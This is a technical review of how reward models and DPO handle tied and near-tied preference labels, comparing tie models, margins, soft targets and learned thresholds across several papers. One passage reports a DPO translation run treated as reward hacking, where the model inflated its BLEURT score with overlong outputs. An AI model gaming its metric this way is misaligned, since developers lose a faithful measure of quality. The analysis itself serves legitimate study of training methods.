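*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proposes a correction for datasets without ties. At each step, the algorithm takes the network's current gap as $\hat\Delta$, solves the bias equation for the true gap, and subtracts the bias term from the current gap in the Bradley–Terry loss.

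As described, the correction appears to change the gap in the wrong direction. The bias term is negative for a positive gap, so subtracting it enlarges the gap in the loss. With θ = 5, a network gap of 0.58 enters the loss as 1. But the recorded win rate of 0.642 fits best when the value in the loss is 0.58, so training shrinks the network's gap further, to 0.33. To recover the true gap, the algorithm would have to treat the network's gap as the true one, compute the bias term at that value and add it. A network gap of 1 would then enter the loss as 0.58, which matches the recorded win rate. Adding the term would also fit the paper's description of the method as a variant of DPO with an offset, in which the winner must lead by a set amount. The code may therefore differ from the description of the correction.

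The researchers tested the correction on HH-RLHF with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, for one pass through the data:

| θ | 1 (ordinary DPO) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.533 | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.596 |

All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test on 240 pairs or a multiple of that. With 240 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the 7.1-point gain at θ = 5 could be chance. The bias theorem doesn't predict a gain in accuracy either, because neither the correction as described nor the repaired one changes the predicted winner once training has converged. If the gain is real, it probably comes from how the altered loss behaves on limited data.

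They then used θ = 5 with the larger Pythia-2.8B. Its responses beat those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons when Llama 3 70B was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 72B was. These rates exclude ties and cases the judges refused to evaluate.

Their only test on separate reward models used random synthetic rewards. They labelled pairs with the Rao–Kupper model, then trained one network with ties as a third outcome and an identical one with ties broken by coin flips and the Bradley–Terry loss. The tie-aware network's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The direction fits the theorem, but the improvement at θ = 5 is much smaller than the error of 0.42 that the theorem predicts for a true gap of 1. Most of the true gaps must have been small, or other errors outweighed this one.

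To get tie labels for a test, the researchers asked the same two large models whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers built smaller training sets with varying shares of ties and compared ordinary DPO with a Rao–Kupper version. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and most clearly when the data contained only ties.

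That last result is weaker than it looks. Every gap is zero when DPO starts, and the tie loss has no gradient there, so training on ties alone should leave the model unchanged apart from numerical noise. The result therefore compares an essentially unchanged model with one that ordinary DPO has trained on nearly arbitrary winners. This is evidence against treating ties as strict preferences, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the tie loss.

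### DPO with each tie model

Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared the two tie models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on Chinese–English and French–English, and Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. Ties made up half of the translation pairs and about 15% of the summary pairs. They set θ = 3 and ν = 1, and varied β.

The 2024 preprint reports quality together with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the reference model. At equal quality, lower divergence is better, because a model that moves far is more likely to be exploiting flaws in the score. The table gives each method's best result and the KL divergence at which it occurred. BLEURT is an automatic measure of translation quality, and the win rate is against human-written summaries.

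| Training | Chinese–English BLEURT (KL) | French–English BLEURT (KL) | Summary win rate (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, ties as strict pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

The table omits one Chinese–English run of ordinary DPO that reached a BLEURT score of 67.7 with translations three times as long as the references. Chen and colleagues treat it as reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the metric.

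The tie models' benefit is clearest in Chinese–English translation, where both matched the best DPO result at less than half the KL divergence. In summarization, the benefit appears at low divergence. The Rao–Kupper model had a win rate of 68.0% at a KL of 12.5 and the Davidson model 67.6% at 12.6, while DPO trained on clear pairs had 63.7% at 10.0 and 62.5% at 26.8. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and every experiment used a single random seed.

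The French–English results are less convincing because the tie models avoid a loss of quality on BLEURT but not on every measure. The Rao–Kupper run with the highest BLEURT produced translations 20% longer than the references, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording, was 31.4, compared with 38.9 for ordinary DPO. Translations were even longer at higher β. One Davidson run produced outputs more than four times too long.

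The Davidson model at ν = 1 is equivalent to half labels with β halved, so the preprint's results also show that half labels can prevent most of the harm from treating ties as strict pairs. The preprint doesn't train either tie model on clear pairs alone, so it doesn't rule out that some of the Rao–Kupper version's advantage comes from its margin on strict pairs.

The score gaps on held-out translations are the strongest evidence that training on ties works as intended. Chen and colleagues built a test set of 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 ties. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs produced gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2 on ties, which was larger than its average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs, so no rescaling would separate the two kinds of pair. The Rao–Kupper version had a standard deviation of 1.3 on ties and an average gap of 2.9 on clear pairs. The Davidson version had a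 standard deviation of 2.0 on ties and an average gap of 4.6 on clear pairs.

They also used each tie model as a classifier that picks the most probable outcome. At θ = 3, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie when the score gap is smaller than 0.85. The rule correctly identified 87.1% of clear pairs and 33.1% of ties using scores from ordinary DPO, compared with 74.5% and 71.7% using scores from the Rao–Kupper version. Overall accuracy rose from 60.1% to 73.1%, but the rule misclassified more clear pairs as ties.

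### TODO

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested a tie-aware form of DPO on general chat. They call the underlying model "tie-rank oriented Bradley–Terry", but its formulas are Rao and Kupper's, with α in place of log θ. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. They counted two responses with the same score as a tie. Ties made up 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the training set, and each tie replaced a strict pair because the total was fixed.

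On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, TODO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Nearly all of this advantage comes from one of the five categories, a group of older preference test sets, where TODO scored 4.9 to 11.8 points higher than DPO. Across the other four categories combined, TODO was ahead in half of the eight comparisons and behind in the other half, and the average difference was close to zero.

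TODO also outperformed DPO without any ties in the data, scoring 73.6 with Mistral to DPO's 71.0. In that case, the two methods differ only in TODO's margin on strict pairs. Raising the share of ties to 30% lowered TODO's score slightly, to 72.5. With Llama, TODO scored best with 10% ties, at 76.8, versus 76.0 with no ties and 75.5 with 30%.

Six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning gave the following averages:

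| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO is ahead in every row. However, its score barely changes as the share of ties rises to 20%, and the Llama model scored 71.06 before any preference training. DPO's score for Mistral rises by more than 4 points when a tenth of the pairs become ties with arbitrary winners, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, TODO did best with no ties for Mistral and with 20% ties for Llama.

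Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which is closer to reward-model developers' intended use. Replacing 17% of the strict training pairs with ties raised accuracy on 1,500 strict pairs from 77.5% to 77.9% with α = 0.5, and from 76.8% to 78.5% with α = 0.1. On UltraFeedback, adding 20% ties lowered accuracy at both settings. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the results only suggest that human ties may be more informative than equal scores from GPT-4.

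The paper gives α = 0.5, but TODO's figures in the comparison with other methods match the runs at α = 0.1. At that value, two responses with equal rewards have only a 5% probability of tying, and the loss is close to ordinary DPO with each tie labeled 0.5 and given double weight. Guo and colleagues didn't test 0.5 labels, so the best result on human ties may not need the Rao–Kupper model.

### Choosing θ

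The three projects chose θ in different ways. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* tried three values on its smallest model and kept the most accurate. Guo and colleagues required that at the start of training, when gaps are near zero, the strict loss be at most 1.0 and the tie loss at most 1.5. Only values of α between about 0.45 and 0.54 satisfy both conditions, which explains their choice of α = 0.5, or θ = 1.65.

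The tie rate in the data gives a simple check. No pair can tie with a probability above (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so a dataset in which a share *t* of the labels are ties needs

$$\theta \geq \frac{1+t}{1-t}$$

Guo and colleagues count 17.0% ties in UltraFeedback and 29.4% in a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. To match these rates, θ must be at least 1.41 and 1.83, respectively. If half of the labels are ties, as in some medical data, θ must be at least 3. Their own setting, α = 0.5, allows at most 24.5% ties, too few for the training sets with 30%. At this setting, a tie is never the most probable outcome, since even two equal responses each win with a probability of 0.38. A classifier that picks the most probable outcome would therefore never predict a tie.

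A poor choice distorts the size of the gaps. Suppose the true θ is 3 and the true gap is 1, and many annotators label the pair:

| θ used in training | 1.1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gap | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.98 |

If θ is too small, the model assigns too little probability to ties, and training on them pulls the scores together. If θ is too large, the margin on strict pairs pushes the scores apart. The order stays correct, but the reward model's scale changes, which changes the strength of the reward during reinforcement learning.

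A large θ can also make DPO training diverge. On UltraFeedback, Guo and colleagues' run without ties diverged at α = 0.8, as did three of four runs at α = 1.2. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, but a larger α increases the gradient on a strict pair. At equal scores, the gradient rises from 0.5 at α = 0 to 0.77 at α = 1.2. The small β of 0.01 is a likelier cause, because to reach a gap of 0.8 the model must raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by 80. Chen and colleagues used a larger margin of log 3 (about 1.10), but at β = 0.1 it requires a change of only 11. The one run at α = 1.2 that did not diverge had 20% ties, which may have kept the model closer to the reference.

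A separate reward model has no β, so developers can make log θ a trainable parameter. This works only if ties occur in the training set at their natural rate. If a developer has added or removed ties, the learned θ will reflect that decision instead of the annotators' threshold. Using a single θ also assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. If one vendor's annotators declare far more ties than another's, as may have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, a separate θ for each vendor would keep that difference from changing the scores.

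## Near-ties and margins that follow preference strength

The Rao–Kupper model applies one margin, log θ, to every strict pair. But annotators often also mark the winner as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and a developer can use that strength to decide how far apart the two scores should be. "Slightly better" is the difficult label because there is a winner but little reason for a wide gap.

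### A margin set by the label

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength label by subtracting a margin *m* from the score gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(m-\Delta)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the margins the team tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The table shows the effect of each margin at the same score gap. The last column covers a case where many annotators compare one pair, 60% of them prefer the first response, and every label has the same margin.

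| Margin | Loss at Δ = 1 | Gradient at Δ = 1 | Gradient at Δ = 3 | Learned gap with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.13 | −0.88 | −0.50 | 2.32 |

A negative gradient means that training widens the gap. With *m* = 3, the gradient still has magnitude ½ when the winner already leads by 3, so the loss keeps pushing the gap past the margin. The last column shows how the margin exaggerates a near-tie. A gap of 2.32 means a predicted win probability of 91% for a response that only 60% of annotators prefer.

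Llama 2's scale avoids this if annotators use it as intended, because near-ties get a margin of 0 or 1. The problem arises when a developer gives every pair the same large margin, or when an annotator labels a slightly better response "significantly better". Chittepu and colleagues report that Llama 2's margin improved the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model mostly on pairs that were easy to separate.

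For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the preference strength (3, 2 or 1) instead of shifting the gap. This has the same effect as repeating the stronger pairs in the data. If all the labels on a pair have the same strength, the weight cancels out and the 60–40 split still gives a gap of 0.41. Chittepu and colleagues report that the scaled loss did better than the margin in Wang's tests.

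### Soft targets between one half and one

The cross-entropy loss used for half labels also accepts a target *p* between 0.5 and 1, which suits near-ties. Its gradient, σ(Δ) − *p*, is zero when σ(Δ) = *p*, so the target fixes the ideal gap:

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Target *p* | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gap | 0 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 2.94 | infinite |

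Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as example soft targets for four strengths of preference, and credit the method to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. Unlike a margin, a soft target can narrow the gap between two scores. If a "slightly better" winner leads by 3, a target of 0.75 gives a gradient of +0.20, which brings the scores closer, while a margin of 1 still pushes them apart.

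Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the target from ratings. If the winner's rating is *q* points higher, the target is σ(γ*q*), so the ideal score gap is γ*q*. They tuned γ on validation accuracy and used the targets in DPO. With GPT-4's ratings, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 7.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO. With votes from Reddit users, which are much noisier, it scored 7.23, compared with 6.49 for ordinary DPO and 6.84 for the model before any preference training. The larger gain on the Reddit data fits the idea that soft targets limit the harm from unreliable winners.

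But a soft target can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on a pair, and each rates their preferred response "slightly better". If each vote gets a target of 0.75 for the response it favours, the average target is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, and the learned reward gap is 0.20, about half of what the votes alone would give. Whether 0.75 is right depends on what the annotators mean by "slightly better".

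### What "slightly better" measures

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* derives the target from an assumption about the population of annotators. Let *z* be the share of people who would pick the first response. The paper assumes that annotators' labels, converted to numbers between 0 and 1, average to *z* whatever scale they use. If *z* is 0.8 and the options are "better", "same" and "worse", the assumption holds when 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

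Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so every scale that satisfies the assumption has the same expected loss. Finer scales reduce the noise in a finite dataset. The complexity result that favoured half labels over coin flips also applies here. It places any such scale between binary labels, which are the noisiest case, and exact knowledge of *z*.

The assumption looks doubtful for human annotators, who are more likely to report the size of a difference than to guess how many people would agree. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the clean one and call it slightly better. The share who prefer it is close to 1, but the "slightly better" label counts as only 0.75. If one answer is blunt and the other gentle, annotators may disagree about which is better, yet each side may call its favourite significantly better. The Bradley–Terry model can't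 represent either case, because a single score gap determines both the size of the difference and the share of people who prefer the higher-scored answer.

The paper's experiments do not test this, because a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The researchers converted its scores to *z* and sampled labels that satisfy the assumption by construction. They then trained two small models on each type of label, with five runs each. Accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

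| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels, with "slightly better" | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact *z* | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding ties. The "slightly better" level then adds 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, neither finer scale gained more than half a point over binary labels. The binary baseline is also weak because each winner is drawn at random with probability *z*, which makes the labels for near-ties almost random. A person who can see a small difference would label those pairs more accurately.

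A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs but replaced some strict pairs with ties. With half of the pairs tied, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 95.3% for Gemma, but RewardBench accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma. The clearest change was the drop in cross-entropy against *z*, from 1.04 to 0.42 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.58 for Gemma. The ties therefore seem to have corrected overconfident score gaps more than wrong rankings. Training on ties alone failed, with RewardBench accuracy of 44% for Llama and 49% for Gemma.

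### Learned thresholds

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* objects to the Rao–Kupper model because a five-level version would have several thresholds to tune by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the tuning by learning the thresholds together with the scores. For a seven-level scale, six thresholds divide the range of score gaps into seven intervals, with ties in the middle. If a label's interval runs from *a* to *b*, its probability is

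$$P = \sigma(b-\Delta) - \sigma(a-\Delta)$$

The probabilistic loss is −log *P*, and its gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta-b) - \sigma(a-\Delta)$$

The gradient is zero halfway between the thresholds. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. The gradient is then −0.44 at a gap of 0, zero at a gap of 1 and +0.74 at a gap of 3, so training pulls the pair toward a gap of 1 from both sides. The strongest label has no upper threshold, so its gradient is −σ(*a* − Δ), the same as that of Llama 2's loss with *m* = *a*, and only this label keeps widening the gap without limit.

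Their second loss, based on margins, adds a penalty for each threshold the gap is on the wrong side of, so a three-level error increases the loss more than a one-level error. As printed, the formula gives "slightly better" and "tie" the same interval, between the two innermost thresholds. If the code follows the formula, this loss treats near-ties as ties.

Both losses need a limit on scale, because once every training pair lies in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by ever larger numbers greater than one keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalising the squared size of the thresholds. In their best version, the thresholds are also symmetric, so "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover intervals of equal width on either side of zero.

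They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences. These are the average accuracies over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Loss scaled by strength | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Hand-set soft targets | 73.8% | 59.9% |
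| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Margin-based loss, learned thresholds | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric version beat the hand-set margin by 3.1 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. It scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, the same in one and lower in two. The other two versions also learned their thresholds but did no better than a hand-set margin, so learning the thresholds can't fully explain the gain. Each result comes from a single random seed.

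A test with corrupted labels gives some idea of how much scores could differ by chance. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved a share of the strength labels up or down one level. This can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it never reverses the winner. RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, against 84.3% with clean labels, and they consider these differences too small to matter. By that standard, a 3-point gain over a hand-set margin in any one setting is also too small to mean much.

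The run with every label shifted scored highest in that range. The paper attributes the stability to the learned thresholds, which it says absorb systematic bias. However, the shifts were random, so an annotator who always overstates differences would be a better test of that claim. A simpler explanation is that the exact strength label hardly affects which response the model ranks first. Replacing labels with completely random ones, which does reverse winners, cut accuracy to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced and to 75.7% when half were.

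Strength labels may still help set the size of the score gaps. On RewardBench, the symmetric model ranked the wrong response higher in 282 cases, with an average gap of 0.50. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model did so in 433 cases, with an average gap of 3.83. The average gaps aren't directly comparable, because the threshold penalty keeps all of the symmetric model's scores small and the ordinary model has no such limit. Dividing each model's gaps in these cases by its typical gap would give a fair comparison.

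Afsharrad and colleagues also checked whether the score gap predicts the annotator's strength label. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. A reward model trained with hand-set margins, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1% and 48.7%. On the training pairs, the symmetric model's exact accuracy was 60.2%, so much of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new pairs.

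### Asking which preference is stronger

Numerical strength labels also depend on each annotator's sense of the scale. Chittepu and colleagues replace them with another comparison. An annotator sees two preferences, say A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. If it is the first, the gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D. With Δ_s for the stronger gap and Δ_w for the weaker one, the loss for a reward model is

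$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(\Delta_s - \mathrm{sg}[\Delta_w]\bigr)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the weaker gap as a fixed number. Suppose the stronger gap is 2 and the weaker gap is 1.5. The stronger gap gets a gradient of −0.38 and grows. Without the operator, the weaker gap would get a gradient of +0.38 and shrink. It could fall below zero, so the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

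The operator also means that the model learns nothing from a preference in a comparison where that preference is the weaker one, so the developer's choice of comparisons determines how much near-ties count. Chittepu and colleagues used twice as many comparisons as preferences. In their iterative scheme, every preference is the stronger one twice. In their random scheme, each preference appears in four comparisons on average. A preference at the 10th percentile of strength is the stronger one in only 0.4 of them on average, compared with 3.6 for a preference at the 90th percentile, so random sampling comes close to discarding the near-ties.

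They tested the method in DPO, not in a separate reward model, and clipped the margins as described earlier. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and UltraFeedback, with strength comparisons computed from the dataset's ratings. The win rate is against ordinary DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge:

| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
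| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Loss scaled by the rating gap | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

The iterative scheme ranks test pairs far better than any other method, but it leads to worse text than the random scheme. Chittepu and colleagues found that it gets more weak preferences right and more strong ones wrong. Weak preferences probably contain more noise, and a language model that fits them at the expense of strong ones learns less about what makes a response good. Chittepu and colleagues support this with a bound on the error of linear reward models, which grows with the sum of 1/*m*² over the training pairs. In that sum, a pair with a margin of 0.1 counts as much as 100 pairs with a margin of 1.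 Neural reward models aren't linear, so the bound is only suggestive.

When GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of 5,000 preferences, the random scheme kept its advantage in generation, with a win rate of 62.2% against 56.9% for the rating margin. It had no advantage in ranking, where its accuracy was 63.0%, against 62.8% for ordinary DPO and 64.0% for the scaled loss.

The large ranking gain of the iterative scheme may depend little on preference strength. To imitate annotators who struggle with close comparisons, Chittepu and colleagues flipped strength comparisons at random, most often when the two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, if one rating gap was 2 points larger than the other, the comparison was correct only 53% of the time. Accuracy rose from 80.6% at the lowest noise level to 84.3% at the highest, and the win rate stayed at 56%. Chittepu and colleagues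 suggest that the noise acts as regularisation. The constantly changing margin might also produce the gain, whichever preference is really stronger. Correct comparisons do seem to matter for generation, because flipping labels uniformly at random lowered the win rates of both schemes.

### Larger margins for similar responses

The methods so far give near-ties small margins. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, do the opposite and give the largest margins to responses that are hard to tell apart. They need no strength labels. For a winner *i* and a loser *j* in the same batch, they compute a cost from the cosine similarity *S* of the network's internal representations and the current score gap:

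$$C_{ij} = \gamma S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_{ij})\bigr)$$

With γ = 0.5, which worked best, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 has a cost of 0.68, and one with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 has a cost of 0.17. Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, then gives each winner a set of weights over the losers in the batch. The winner's margin is the weighted sum of the costs. In the printed formula, these weights add up to one divided by the batch size, so the margin in a batch of 64 could never exceed 0.016. That is too small to matter, so the code probably rescales the margin.

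A 2-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on 40,000 pairs scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1 and 64.5% for no margin. Li and colleagues copied the two baseline figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. In their experiment with 20% label noise, they ran the baselines themselves, and APLOT averaged 76.2% over three test sets, compared with 74.0% for the fixed margin and 72.4% for no margin.

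Zhou and colleagues reported gains from the reverse policy, using a penalty that caps the gap between similar responses. Both policies can work, but on different data. If two solutions to an equation differ in one digit and a program has checked the answer, a large margin teaches the model to notice the digit. But if the responses are paraphrases and a hesitant annotator chose the winner, the same margin magnifies an arbitrary choice.

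### When a margin helps

A margin amplifies any imbalance in the labels, even one due to chance. If annotators split 52–48 on a pair that is really a tie, the ordinary loss gives a reward gap of 0.08, while a margin of 3 on every label gives 0.78. Large margins are therefore best kept for pairs whose winner is close to certain, either because a program has verified it or because several annotators agreed independently. One annotator's "significantly better" is weaker evidence, since that annotator may tend to give strong ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, this tendency seems to differ between vendors. If one vendor's annotators say "significantly better" where another's say "slightly better", Llama 2's scale gives equivalent pairs margins of 3 and 1. As with θ, fitting separate thresholds for each vendor could correct for the difference, but Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set for all annotators.

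For near-ties, a soft target or no margin is better arithmetically. The experimental evidence is less clear. Afsharrad and colleagues made twelve comparisons, and the hand-set margin beat the hand-set soft targets in eight of them. They tested one kind of soft target with one seed, so badly chosen targets could explain the result, but it gives little reason to expect soft targets to improve accuracy without tuning.

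Before building strength labels into the loss, a developer can test whether they help by shuffling them among the pairs, leaving each pair's winner unchanged, and retraining with several seeds. If accuracy and the quality of the generated text stay the same, the benefit comes from having a margin, and a single fixed margin would be simpler.

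## Which pairs should be labelled as ties

A tie loss helps only if the two items deserve similar scores, but annotators may also choose "same" when they can't judge the pair or when the items have offsetting strengths. The choice of pairs can therefore matter more than the choice of tie loss.

### Ties between passing videos

*SoliReward*, a method for video reward models, builds its ties from labels on single videos rather than from comparisons between two videos. Annotators watched one video at a time and marked it pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformity (a malformed hand, for example) and semantic alignment, meaning how well the video matches its prompt. They labelled 250,000 training videos this way.

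The team then formed pairs from these labels. A passing and a failing video make a strict pair, and two passing videos make a tie, which the team calls a win-tie. Two failing videos would make a lose-tie, but the team left these out because one failure may be much worse than another. The videos in a pair can come from different prompts, so prompts with only one video are usable. Accuracy on plausibility and deformity was almost unchanged, at 76.74% compared with 76.77% for pairs from the same prompt.

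The final training set had 350,000 strict pairs and 150,000 win-ties. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with labels of 0.5 for the win-ties. The training settings also include a reward margin of 3.0 that doesn't appear in the printed loss, so the code may push strict pairs further apart than that loss would.

Five annotators labelled a small sample in two ways, by judging single videos and by comparing pairs. They agreed on 77.3% of the single-video judgements and 54.7% of the comparisons. Part of that difference arises because single videos were marked only pass or fail, so two annotators would often agree by chance. Chance agreement, calculated from the reliability scores, was about 55% for single videos and 30% for pairs, which implies that the comparison task had at least four options. After correction for chance, agreement was still higher for single videos, at 0.49 against 0.35 on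 a scale where 1 is perfect.

Agreement of 77% also means that each annotator mislabels about 13% of videos, if annotators make mistakes independently and equally often. If half of the videos truly pass and one annotator labels each, about a quarter of the win-ties will contain a video that should have failed.

### Why two failures make a poor tie

Pass/fail labels contain some information about degrees of quality, because annotators disagree more about borderline videos. Suppose 40% of annotators would pass a video with a slightly stiff walk, and 2% would pass one in which a person's legs merge. Of two good videos, suppose 98% would pass one and 90% the other. The table shows the score gap the standard loss would learn for each pair if many annotators labelled both videos and the developer formed pairs from all the labels, with half labels for ties.

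| Pair, with the share of annotators who pass each video | Strict pairs only | With win-ties | With win-ties and lose-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good videos (98% and 90%) | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Two bad videos (40% and 2%) | 3.49 | 3.21 | 0.80 |

Win-ties nearly remove the score gap between the good videos and barely change the gap between the bad ones. Adding lose-ties shrinks the gap between the bad videos to a quarter of its size. A generator trained on those scores would get little extra reward for turning merged legs into a stiff walk, yet it needs that kind of improvement most while many of its videos still fail.

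Win-ties can also keep the reward model from learning a useful distinction, if the video that 98% of annotators pass really is better. The *SoliReward* appendix therefore proposes a test for each quality dimension. The developer asks whether two passing videos must be equal in quality on that dimension, or at most negligibly different. If one could still be clearly better, the dimension doesn't suit win-ties.

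Deformity probably meets this condition, because a body with nothing wrong can hardly become less deformed. Semantic alignment is more doubtful, since one passing video may match more of the prompt's details than another. Developers have to judge whether a criterion meets the condition, and the team reports no measurements of this. The forced-choice test suggested for the coin-flip assumption would work here too. If annotators often agree on a winner between two passing videos, the videos differ in ways that the "pass" label doesn't record.

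### Results with and without lose-ties

The team trained three reward models for plausibility and deformity, then used each one to fine-tune HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video generator, with reinforcement learning. The first reward model used only strict pairs. The second added win-ties with half labels. The third was a three-outcome model that used the same strict pairs and win-ties, plus 150,000 lose-ties.

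| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Human fidelity of videos | Motion quality of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Bradley–Terry, strict pairs only | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Three-outcome, with win-ties and lose-ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Half labels, with win-ties only | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Human fidelity comes from VBench2, an automatic benchmark that averages scores for anatomy, clothes and identity. Motion quality comes from another video reward model.

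Win-ties with half labels did best in every column, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lose-ties, because the three-outcome run both added them and changed the loss. The new loss also puts a margin on strict pairs. Training the three-outcome model with win-ties only, and training with half labels on both kinds of tie, would separate the effect of lose-ties from that of the loss.

The differences in accuracy are also small. The win-tie model leads the three-outcome model by 0.5 points, but elsewhere the paper gives an accuracy of 78.48% for what appears to be the same win-tie model, a discrepancy of 0.2 points. The team doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

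The three-outcome run scored higher than the win-tie run on the anatomy component of the fidelity score (0.925 against 0.916), although its anatomy score should have been lower if lose-ties stop a reward model from distinguishing degrees of deformity. The win-tie run's advantage in fidelity came from identity (0.860 against 0.792) and clothes (0.923 against 0.892).

The case for adding win-ties is stronger, because the team repeated that comparison with a different network design, which takes the score from the model's probability of answering "yes". Fidelity rose from 0.867 to 0.886, with gains in all three components. The rise was smaller than with the main design (0.869 to 0.900), but a gain in both designs is less likely to be due to chance.

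The objection to lose-ties applies mainly to ties that a developer builds from separate "fail" labels, which involve no comparison of how bad the two videos are. An annotator who sees two bad videos side by side and calls them equal has made that comparison. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) uses ties that annotators declared themselves. It trains a three-outcome model with θ = 5, the value *Reward Lightning* also uses, and reports that the score gaps of tied pairs clustered near zero while clear wins kept large gaps.

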